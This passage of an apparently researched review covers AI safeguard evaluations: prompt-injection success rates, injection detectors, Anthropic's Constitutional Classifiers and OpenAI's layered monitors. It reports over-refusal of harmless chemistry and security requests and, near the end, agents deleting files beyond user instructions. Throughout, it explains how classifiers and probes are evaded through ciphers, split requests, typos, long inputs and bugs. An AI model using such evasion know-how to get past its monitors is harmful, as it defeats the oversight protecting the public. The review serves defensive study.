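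A model that resists known attacks may still fall for new ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fall for less than 1% of attacks reused from human testers. In the same study, a group of AI agents that shared notes as they searched for new injections still succeeded in attacking frontier models.

Training against such attackers has had limited success so far. *AdvSim2Real* (2026) trained a web agent in a simulated web environment against an adversary that planted instructions. Before this training, the agent completed 74.9% of its tasks with no attack, but only 23.0% when the instructions were planted by Kimi K3, a frontier model not used in the training. After training, it completed 30.7% under the same attack. These figures count completed tasks, so in some failures the agent may not have obeyed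 the attacker.

### Separate detectors for hidden instructions

Anthropic's July system card also shows how much separate safeguards add. In coding and computer-use tasks, probes check what the agent's tools return before the agent acts on it. For browser tasks, Anthropic tested its "auto mode", which combines these probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. For models that reason before answering, the table gives the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

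| Task | Model | Model alone | With separate safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03 (23 of 40) | 2.09 (15 of 40) |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56 (13 of 40) | 0.18 (4 of 40) |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45 (8 of 40) | 0.41 (11 of 40) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14 (7 of 14) | 5.11 (8 of 14) |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54 (1 of 14) | 0.25 (1 of 14) |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5 (81 of 129) | 0.08 (1 of 129) |
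| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70 (11 of 129) | 0 (0 of 129) |
| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7 (71 of 129) | 0 (0 of 129) |

In coding and computer use, replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 helped much more than adding probes to Opus 4.8. In the browser, auto mode helped more than the newer model did. This may be because the action classifier only has to detect that the agent is about to do something dangerous, and doesn't have to recognise the injection itself. But the tests also differ in other ways, such as the number of attempts the attacker had per scenario, which was 200 in coding and 10 in the browser.

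A model can also resist hidden instructions well in one setting and poorly in another. Mythos 5 was among the most robust models in coding, but nearly 30% of the browser attacks against it succeeded when it had no separate safeguards.

In an earlier browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

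Operators who don't use a developer's own safeguards can choose from many openly available detectors, but published scores are a poor guide to which one will work. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 of them on three benchmarks. BIPIA plants instructions in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents at work, and Liu used them to produce realistic tool outputs with and without planted instructions. The table shows the percentage of injections that each of five detectors caught when Liu set it to flag 1% of harmless texts. The last column shows the percentage of harmless AgentDojo tasks that each detector would interrupt at its default threshold.

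| Detector | Caught: BIPIA | Caught: AgentDojo | Caught: τ-bench | Harmless tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 59.8 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 | 28.9 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 17.5 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M (Meta) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 2.1 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

At the default threshold, the 15 detectors flagged from zero to more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. PIGuard was the best of them on BIPIA but one of the worst on AgentDojo. It flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo outputs, including a plain confirmation that a password had changed. Because an agent reads several outputs per task, these false positives would interrupt more than half of its tasks.

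The training data explains much of this pattern. PIGuard's developers trained it on 1,116 BIPIA inputs. They also trained it on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu later planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts and not inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing other attacks. As far as Liu could find, Horizon-Labs's developers used none of the benchmarks' attacks, but they trained the detector on instructions planted in documents and tool outputs. It was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. Detectors seem to benefit more from training on the form of input they will face than from training on the specific attacks.

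Giving a detector the user's request doesn't reliably help either. Liu gave the request to two general-purpose models, which caught 54% to 78% of the injections in the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best specialised detectors. Sheltron's detection rate on AgentDojo fell from 20.1% to 9.0% when Liu added the request to its input. Sheltron's documentation doesn't describe this use, so its developers may not have trained it to use the request.

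Almost every detector missed most planted instructions that asked for a harmless but unrelated task. PIGuard caught 93% of these in BIPIA, probably because of its training data, and the next best detector caught 39%. These figures come from fixed attacks. Liu expects an attacker who adapts to a particular detector to get past it more often.

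## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: design, robustness and cost

Liu tested detectors on fixed attacks, whereas Anthropic has paid people to keep attacking its Constitutional Classifiers until an attack succeeds. Anthropic has also published how often each version refused ordinary requests and what it cost to run. Together these provide unusually detailed evidence of how an external filter performs when people change their requests to get past it.

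The classifiers cover few subjects. Sharma and colleagues designed the 2025 version to prevent universal jailbreaks that would help people without scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They argue that someone without this training couldn't recognise a wrong answer, and so would need detailed, correct answers to nearly every question in a long process. If so, a filter could let some harmful answers through and still prevent most of the harm.

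Sharma and colleagues illustrate the classifiers' effect with a 50-step process in which every step must succeed. With an unrestricted model, each step succeeds 95% of the time, so the whole process succeeds 0.95^50, or about 7.7%, of the time. They assume that, with the classifiers, an attacker gets a full answer 60% of the time and an answer with half the detail 40% of the time, and that the less detailed answer works half the time. The success rate per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the rate for the whole process to 0.77^50, or about 0.0002%. The size of this reduction depends on treating the steps as independent. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who could ask follow-up questions and retry failed steps would do much better.

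### How the 2025 system worked

The published example constitution covers chemical weapons. It forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals and permits high-school chemistry. It also lists unrelated harms, such as phishing, as topics the classifiers should let through, so that they learn to block only content related to chemical weapons. Blocking phishing is left to the model's own refusals.

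Anthropic turned this list into training data in four steps:

1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, wrote requests for every topic on the list and then wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Another model removed answers that were accidental refusals.
3. Software produced variants of the remaining examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes in combination. Each variant kept its original label.
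4. Anthropic added ordinary harmless requests from contractors, then trained the classifiers on the whole collection.

Including the synthetic examples of permitted topics improved robustness by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues also got better results by starting from a model without refusal training. They suggest that refusal training gives a model a broad definition of harm, which conflicts with the constitution's narrower one.

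The input classifier checked the whole request before the model answered. It blocked forbidden topics and any attempt to set up a code for the conversation, whatever the coded content was. The second rule guarded against coded answers that the output classifier might not have been able to interpret, but it also blocked people who wanted to play with ciphers.

The output classifier predicted at every token, from the text so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful. If its score passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 1.17% of the attempts extracted harmful information before the system stopped the answer.

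### Tests of the 2025 system

Anthropic began with a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. No submission elicited answers to all ten with at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gave. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for practical use.

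Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of the participants' prompts to measure what each layer added. The attack success rate was about 16% for the helpful-only model and 14% for the model with trained-in refusals. Adding the input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The helpful-only model's rate was low probably because many participants had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful.

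Anthropic then built a version for deployment. It trained smaller classifiers on a chemical-weapons constitution with a longer list of permitted topics, and tested them on synthetic jailbreak prompts, including some disguised in ways that the training data didn't include. According to Anthropic, the attack success rate fell from 86% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone to 4.4% with the classifiers.

The 86% covers only disguised requests that were still answerable, because Sharma and colleagues discarded every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. It does not show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered most harmful requests. Trained-in refusals stopped about one in seven of the attacks tested, and about one in eight of the successful ones in the replayed sample. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may refuse more of these attacks.

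One alternative to classifiers is more refusal training. In preliminary experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained a model on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to code.

The deployed version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude. Conversations in Anthropic's sample averaged about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output, so nearly all of the added computation came from reading the input. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase.

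The effect on chemists was much larger than the average. Claude itself refused 3.6% of harmless conversations about chemistry, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors, which suggests that the small ones didn't have enough chemistry knowledge to tell advanced questions from dangerous ones.

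In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the classifiers that covered chemical weapons. The challenge had eight questions, and the 339 participants who got past at least one spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in real use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the classifiers. However, a real attacker could take longer than a week and would have no reason to report the method.

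### Harm that appears only in the exchange

The 2025 system checked requests and answers separately, so neither classifier examined the two together. The disguised answers mentioned earlier made sense only alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues also found attacks that scattered the parts of a harmful request through harmless-looking material, so that the request became recognisable only once the model started to answer.

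Such disguises can also make the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA's hardest questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. So a filter can reduce harm even when it fails to block an attack, by forcing the attacker to use a disguise that makes the answers worse. But one attack reduced accuracy considerably less than the other, so attackers can probably find disguises that reduce it less still.

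Cunningham and colleagues addressed this problem with an exchange classifier, which scores the request and then keeps scoring the conversation as the answer grows. They gave their standard input classifier the answer as well as the request, which didn't require a new training method.

An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give. Testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

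The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the two separate classifiers. Those had used a small model to check answers and a larger one to check requests, while the exchange classifier used the larger model for both.

### What a cascade costs

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so Anthropic built a cascade to avoid running its best classifier on all of them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give the average cost per exchange as

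C = c1 + f × c2

where c1 is the cost of the cheap classifier, c2 is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the share of exchanges passed on. They measure f on harmless traffic only, because they assume that harmful requests are too rare to affect the bill.

Anthropic's first cascade illustrates the formula. Its first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the second-stage classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units, 57% less than running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 units, or 77% of the total, which matches the share reported in the redesign paper.

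By the same formula, passing on 5% of traffic instead of 10% would reduce compute only from 0.433 to 0.383 units. Using almost no compute for the first check would reduce it to about 0.10, even with f unchanged. Anthropic therefore replaced the first classifier with a probe. The new system passed on 5.5% of traffic, so it should use about 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055 units, 7.9 times less than the first cascade. Cunningham and colleagues report an eightfold reduction.

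The first classifier in a cascade can flag harmless exchanges more often because a flag triggers a second check instead of a refusal. The second check delays only a small share of exchanges. But the second classifier, which uses more compute, runs only on flagged exchanges, so an attacker who can reliably get past the first classifier has got past both. When Anthropic built its first cascade, it set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. This precaution helps less against attacks that nobody has collected yet.

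### The probe and the external classifier

At each token, Anthropic's probe combines the guarded model's activations from every layer into a single number, the log-odds that the exchange is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier.

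When a simple probe monitors an answer in progress, one odd token can produce a high score and end a harmless answer. Anthropic reduces this risk by averaging the probe's log-odds over 16 consecutive tokens during training and using a similar running average in deployment.

The training labels are the other problem. They apply to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange usually starts with harmless text. If training treated every token equally, the probe would learn to score innocent openings as half suspicious. Anthropic instead gives the average log-odds z_t at token t the weight

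a_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens in the exchange. Suppose three points in a harmful exchange have log-odds of −2, 0 and 3. Their weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%, so training concentrates on the point where the harm shows and mostly ignores the opening. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts nearly all the weight on the worst false alarm. This is appropriate because a single false alarm can interrupt the answer.

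Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks on other systems. With each classifier set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It beat the low-compute classifier from the first cascade and nearly matched the high-compute one. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so screening with less compute may again mean that more of scientists' harmless requests are flagged.

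In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score is high enough, an external classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two sets of log-odds:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the result is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 2 = 0.75. With a threshold of 0, the system would block this exchange even though the classifier alone would have passed it.

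Combining the probe with an external classifier worked better than using either alone or pairing two external classifiers, because the probe's scores were less closely correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the same data that they used to measure success, which normally makes results look better than they are. This probably matters little here, since equal weights did almost as well.

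Google developed a similar design for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues rely on their probe when its score is very high or very low and send only the uncertain cases to a language model. The probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash together made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

### Comparing the four versions

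The table shows Cunningham and colleagues' results for each stage of the redesign. The compute figures cover only the safeguards and are scaled so that the 2025 design equals 100.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
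| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe plus external classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 40-fold reduction in compute that Anthropic reports compares the last row with the exchange classifier; compared with the 2025 design, the reduction is about 29-fold. The cascade and the probe account for only part of this, because a newer version of the compute-heavy classifier by itself used a third of the compute of the original exchange classifier.

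Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to compute on Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the original. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement because the 23.7% was measured against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which took less compute to run than Opus 4. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that uses more compute.

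The reported fall in refusals needs a larger correction. Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025 and calls it an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the 2025 design with a comparable threshold, it refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that rebuilt version. It also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it.

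The robustness figures are based on very few discovered vulnerabilities. If the exchange classifier were no better than the separate classifiers, and each of the 15 vulnerabilities found in the two systems was equally likely to come from any attempt, there would still be about a 25% chance of finding two or fewer in the exchange classifier. The same calculation for the final system and the 2025 design gives about 15%. The steady decline down the table makes a real improvement likely, but the table is weak evidence of its size.

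Anthropic also replaced four of the eight target questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two versions. The guarded model changed too, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 and then to Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues expect the first change of model to matter little, because earlier work found that most of the system's robustness comes from the classifiers. Still, the vulnerability counts are for the whole system, so improvements in Sonnet 4.5's trained-in refusals may have contributed to the final result.

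Testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, but no attack that got answers to all eight questions with half the detail an unguarded model gives. Bounty participants had found no such attack on the first cascade either, but expert testers outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme that finds no universal jailbreak therefore does not show that none exists.

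### Why most flags are false

Anthropic ran the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without blocking anything, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, or one in 2,000. Blocking queries at that rate would rarely affect an average user, but most of the people affected may still be innocent, as in the earlier invented example.

The following numbers are invented, apart from the flag rate. Out of a million exchanges, a 0.05% flag rate produces 500 flags. Suppose 10 of the million exchanges are harmful and the filter catches 9 of them. The other 491 flags, or 98%, are then false, even though the filter catches 90% of the harm and wrongly flags fewer than one in 2,000 harmless exchanges. In general, the false share of flags is

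1 − (r × h) / q

where r is the share of harmful exchanges that the filter catches, h is the share of traffic that is harmful, and q is the share of traffic flagged. The table keeps r at 90% and q at 0.05%.

| Harmful exchanges per million | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 491 | 98% |
| 100 | 90 | 410 | 82% |
| 300 | 270 | 230 | 46% |

Most flags would be correct only if more than about one in 3,600 exchanges were harmful. Serious attempts to build weapons of mass destruction are presumably much rarer. A single flag is therefore weak evidence against a user, and an operator who closed accounts on that basis would mostly punish innocent users.

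The false flags also fall on a small group. If chemistry and biology make up 1% of traffic in this example, they account for 10,000 of every million exchanges. If all 491 false flags in the first row fall on those exchanges, the filter interrupts nearly 5% of them. That is far above the average of 0.05% and close to the 3.4% of harmless chemistry conversations that the 2025 classifiers blocked.

### Subjects the classifiers don't cover

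The classifiers' good results apply to weapons of mass destruction, where a written list can separate most ordinary science from dangerous detail. Cybersecurity is harder because harmless and harmful requests overlap more. The probe Kramár and colleagues chose missed 42% of harmful cyber requests that another model had rewritten to hide their purpose, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a filter, missed 21%. Flash also flagged 14% of short, harmless security questions that resembled attacks. These results suggest that Anthropic's figures would not carry over to other subjects without new work. They don't show that Google's methods are worse, because its filters were tested differently from Anthropic's.

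*State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, supports this view. The speaker, whose team tests models for several leading developers, says that robustness varies a lot between subjects and companies. The team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on a narrow set of biological requests. The speaker attributes recent gains to targeted investment, such as in separate classifiers, rather than to more capable models. Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5 with such classifiers, but the model's own refusals are still the main protection on any subject the classifiers don't cover.

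### Who tested the classifiers

Anthropic set the target questions, grading method and rewards in its own tests and reported the results. This gives it some control over how strong the system looks, although it has published failures as well as successes. The UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and FAR.AI also attacked versions of the redesigned system, and the speaker in *State of Jailbreaks* describes finding attacks on Constitutional Classifiers and helping Anthropic fix them.

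Results from outside Anthropic are less reassuring than the final row of its table. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers, a name that covers both generations. The AI Security Institute found that every system it had tested could be bypassed in some way, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The classifiers appear to make attacks slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

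Some failures came from software bugs rather than from classifier inaccuracy. During the 2025 bounty programme, one submission seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but it worked because a bug let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Cunningham and colleagues also found infrastructure bugs that worked as jailbreaks. An external filter is additional software that has to be connected to the model and run correctly every time, while a trained-in refusal needs no such connection.

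### A probe's dependence on the guarded model

Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate what Claude writes more easily than the internal activations that the probe uses. That may be true, but ordinary changes in wording can still alter the activations enough to affect a probe.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found that a typo changed a model's activations sharply at the misspelled word, but most of the effect disappeared within about ten tokens. They then trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect malicious requests from the last token of the user's message. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless messages, the probe caught 97.4% of malicious messages when they were cleanly typed, but 85.4% when each message had about three small errors, mostly near the end.

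Averaging over the last 16 tokens, much as Anthropic's probe does, reduced the loss from 12 points to less than one. The averaged probe lost 4.5 points when every second word had a typo. New kinds of data were a bigger problem than typos. The single-token probe had an AUC of 0.998 on familiar datasets, but on datasets left out of their training, the study's five probe designs scored between 0.81 and 0.92, even without typos.

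Long inputs can be just as damaging, as Kramár and colleagues found with older probe designs. Their simplest probe, which averages over the whole input, missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long documents, because the harmless text diluted the signal. Anthropic averages over a short stretch instead, which should avoid most of this problem. But its comparison of probes with external classifiers used exchanges of at most 20,000 tokens, while some of Google's test prompts ran to about a million.

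These weaknesses matter more in the final system than they would if the probe only supplemented the external classifier, because the system calls that classifier only when the probe detects harm. If a change in the input hides the harm from the probe, only the model's own refusal is left, and that refusal depends on the same activations as the probe.

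## OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and GPT-6: trained robustness with monitors around it

Anthropic's final system runs its external classifier only if a probe detects harm. OpenAI put a similar cascade around GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, but with more than one trigger. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI worked more on the model's own refusals. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the work in that order, so we can use the two launches to roughly compare what each kind of improvement achieved.

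GPT-5.6 comes in three versions: Sol (the most capable), Terra and Luna. OpenAI rates all three "High" for capability in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. Only "Critical" is higher in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. The monitors described here cover these subjects.

### GPT-5.6's layers, from refusal training to account review

Refusal training is the first layer of protection, and in biology it made GPT-5.6 more useful but not safer. In OpenAI's tests without the monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol replied safely to 94.3% of the most severe biology prompts, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5, and wrongly refused 1.1% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 8.3%. In cybersecurity, its safety score on prompts from real use rose from 0.928 to 0.981. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 against attackers who adapt over several turns.

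GPT-5.6 introduced activation classifiers, probes that can pause a reply from Sol or Terra for a second check. If the second check is correct, a false alarm only delays the reply briefly, whereas a false alarm from Anthropic's 2025 output classifier left the user without the answer. This should let OpenAI set the classifiers to react to weaker signs. OpenAI applies this step only to higher-risk uses.

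The fast topic classifier scans every conversation and identifies its subject, but doesn't judge whether the content is dangerous. Sol and Terra have two kinds of topic classifier, one that reads activations and an updated version of the one OpenAI used with earlier models. A match from either sends the conversation to the next check, so an attacker has to hide the subject from both.

The next check is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It compares the reply with a list of threats and blocks the reply if it falls into a high-risk category. OpenAI deliberately makes this monitor stricter than the model's trained-in refusals. For example, the monitor blocks some help with dual-use laboratory work that the model may give. A blocked reply therefore isn't necessarily one the model should have refused to give.

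Finally, if an account repeatedly triggers the monitors, an automated system examines it more closely, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI may then monitor the account more, block more of its requests, restrict its access to biology or cybersecurity help, or ban it. Businesses that serve many people through one account can attach an identifier to each user's requests, so that OpenAI can act against one user without cutting off the rest.

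OpenAI reviews accounts because it expects serious harm to require repeated help from the model. It assumes that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need tailored help with many steps, so frequent refusals or a ban would slow them down even if some answers got through. It expects a serious cyberattack to take dozens to hundreds of exchanges. It therefore worries less about a jailbreak that works on one request than about a universal jailbreak, which works across many.

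### What the monitors catch and miss

OpenAI tested the monitoring system on difficult examples, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators found, and synthetic examples. The table shows recall, the percentage of harmful examples that the system flagged.

| Subject | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged from the reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
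| Cybersecurity | 74.9 | 79.8 | 80.6 |

The overall figures are higher than those for either check, so they presumably count an example as caught if at least one check flags it. If the two checks missed examples independently, both would miss 0.123 × 0.103 = 1.3% of the biology examples and 0.251 × 0.202 = 5.1% of the cybersecurity examples. The system missed 5.2% and 19.4%, about four times as many, so the two checks seem to miss many of the same examples. In cybersecurity, checking the prompt as well as the reply added less than one percentage point to the share caught.

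The system did about as well on less familiar threats. OpenAI asked testers to attempt six tasks that stand in for creating new biological threats, and it reports an early recall of 93.5% on their key prompts.

OpenAI gives no false-positive rate with these figures, so we can't tell how many harmless conversations the monitors block at this recall. It says that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and that they can interfere with harmless use. Users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. The increase in blocking may reflect better detection, a lower threshold or both.

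OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours for automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of multi-step cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, Sol completed 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking on, the success rate was 10.0% at first and 0% after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

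The 83.6% also shows that Sol's own refusals stopped few of these tasks, even without a jailbreak. Its policy may allow them, or OpenAI may have relaxed the refusals for the test. Either way, the monitors caused almost all of the drop from 83.0% to 10.0%. The later drop to 0% is weaker evidence, because OpenAI made its changes after studying this attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of its own tests, often within hours. They worked on long tasks such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and didn't seem to make the model less capable. The institute's testers could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which a real attacker couldn't. OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expects more testing to find similar ones. The monitors apparently stop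 known attacks well but are much less reliable against new ones.

### How much GPT-6 Astra's refusals improved

GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI kept the monitor design from GPT-5.6 and added new training against jailbreaks. It tested the model without the production safeguards, using a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by other AI models. It later added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model resisted.

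| Subject and severity | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8 | 97.3 | 85.8 | 73.8 |
| Biology, severe | 10.3 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6 | 94.7 | 89.5 | 77.0 |
| Violence, severe | 48.3 | 98.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0 | 91.5 | 79.8 | 87.5 |

The comparison exaggerates the improvement because the attacking models wrote these prompts to beat earlier GPT models, and any new model with different weaknesses would probably do better on them. GPT-5.6 Sol's 10.3% also does not mean that it answers nine in ten severe biology requests in general.

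The training still seems to have taught Astra to resist attacks beyond those it was trained on. Half the prompts in each category came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra resisted 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts overall, so even if it resisted every one from the familiar attacker, it must have resisted at least 83% of those from the unfamiliar one. OpenAI also reports better results against attackers that adapt to Astra's replies over several turns, which is a harder test.

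The biology test is a fairer comparison because OpenAI didn't choose its prompts just to defeat earlier models. Unsafe replies to the most severe prompts fell from 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2% for Astra, and those to dual-use prompts fell from 8.9% to 3.0%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. Astra's average safety score on cybersecurity conversations from real use was slightly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.970 compared with 0.983). The new training evidently helped much more with deliberate attacks than with ordinary cybersecurity requests.

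OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Luna tends to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones, which may explain some of its apparent robustness. The model refused 4.2% of harmless biology prompts, compared with 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

An outside test of the whole system also found an improvement. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sent requests to Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Astra refused more of both kinds, but it also separated them better. Youden's J, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones, rose from 0.65 to 0.78. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the new training.

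Attackers had less success against Astra's full system than against GPT-5.6's. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks that bypassed OpenAI's policies without making the model much less capable, and none found one that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and then added protections against them.

### Refusals that depend on the account

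Astra helps with many dual-use cybersecurity tasks under its standard refusal boundary. OpenAI switches higher-risk accounts to a more conservative boundary, under which Astra refuses most of these tasks. OpenAI's monitors also use more context when checking requests from those accounts.

This combines the two approaches. The decision that a user is risky comes from outside the model and can draw on weeks of activity across many conversations. The model still does the refusing, so it can give the user a safer answer instead of an error message.

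In biology, Astra scored 0.977 for safe completion under the conservative boundary and 0.970 on dual-use prompts under the standard boundary. The two scores may be based on different definitions of a safe reply, so they don't show how much switching boundaries helps.

The switch also makes the layers less independent, even though OpenAI trains its biology refusals and its classifiers separately. If the monitors miss an attacker's requests, OpenAI may never flag the account, and the model will keep using its standard boundary. An attacker with a new account may also start with the standard boundary. If OpenAI wrongly flags a security researcher, the model and the monitors may both become stricter with them.

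OpenAI uses the same approach for age. It estimates which users may be under 18 and has trained Astra to apply stricter rules to them on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders.

An outside signal can also loosen the safeguards. Daybreak Blue, for example, is a form of access for security professionals OpenAI has vetted. The table shows the percentage of defensive tasks that Astra completed with and without this access.

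| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a test exploit to confirm a flaw | 2.4 | 92 |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4 | 76.9 |

These figures give some idea of how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users, which the recall figures don't measure. Astra can do most of this work, but its safeguards prevent nearly all of it for a defender with standard access. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the difference comes from the model's refusals and how much from the monitors. Vetted users still face limits. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cybersecurity work, which covers activity outside the programme's purpose.

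### Blocking in real time and reviewing afterwards

Astra also has a misalignment monitor, which checks the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes as it works. OpenAI calls it misalignment when an agent goes beyond the user's instructions, for instance by deleting files the user wanted to keep. This may happen even if the user asked for nothing harmful. The table shows when each of Astra's safeguards can act.

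| Safeguard | What it is for | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusal | Harmful requests | As the model replies |
| Activation classifiers | Harmful content in a reply | During the reply, which they can pause |
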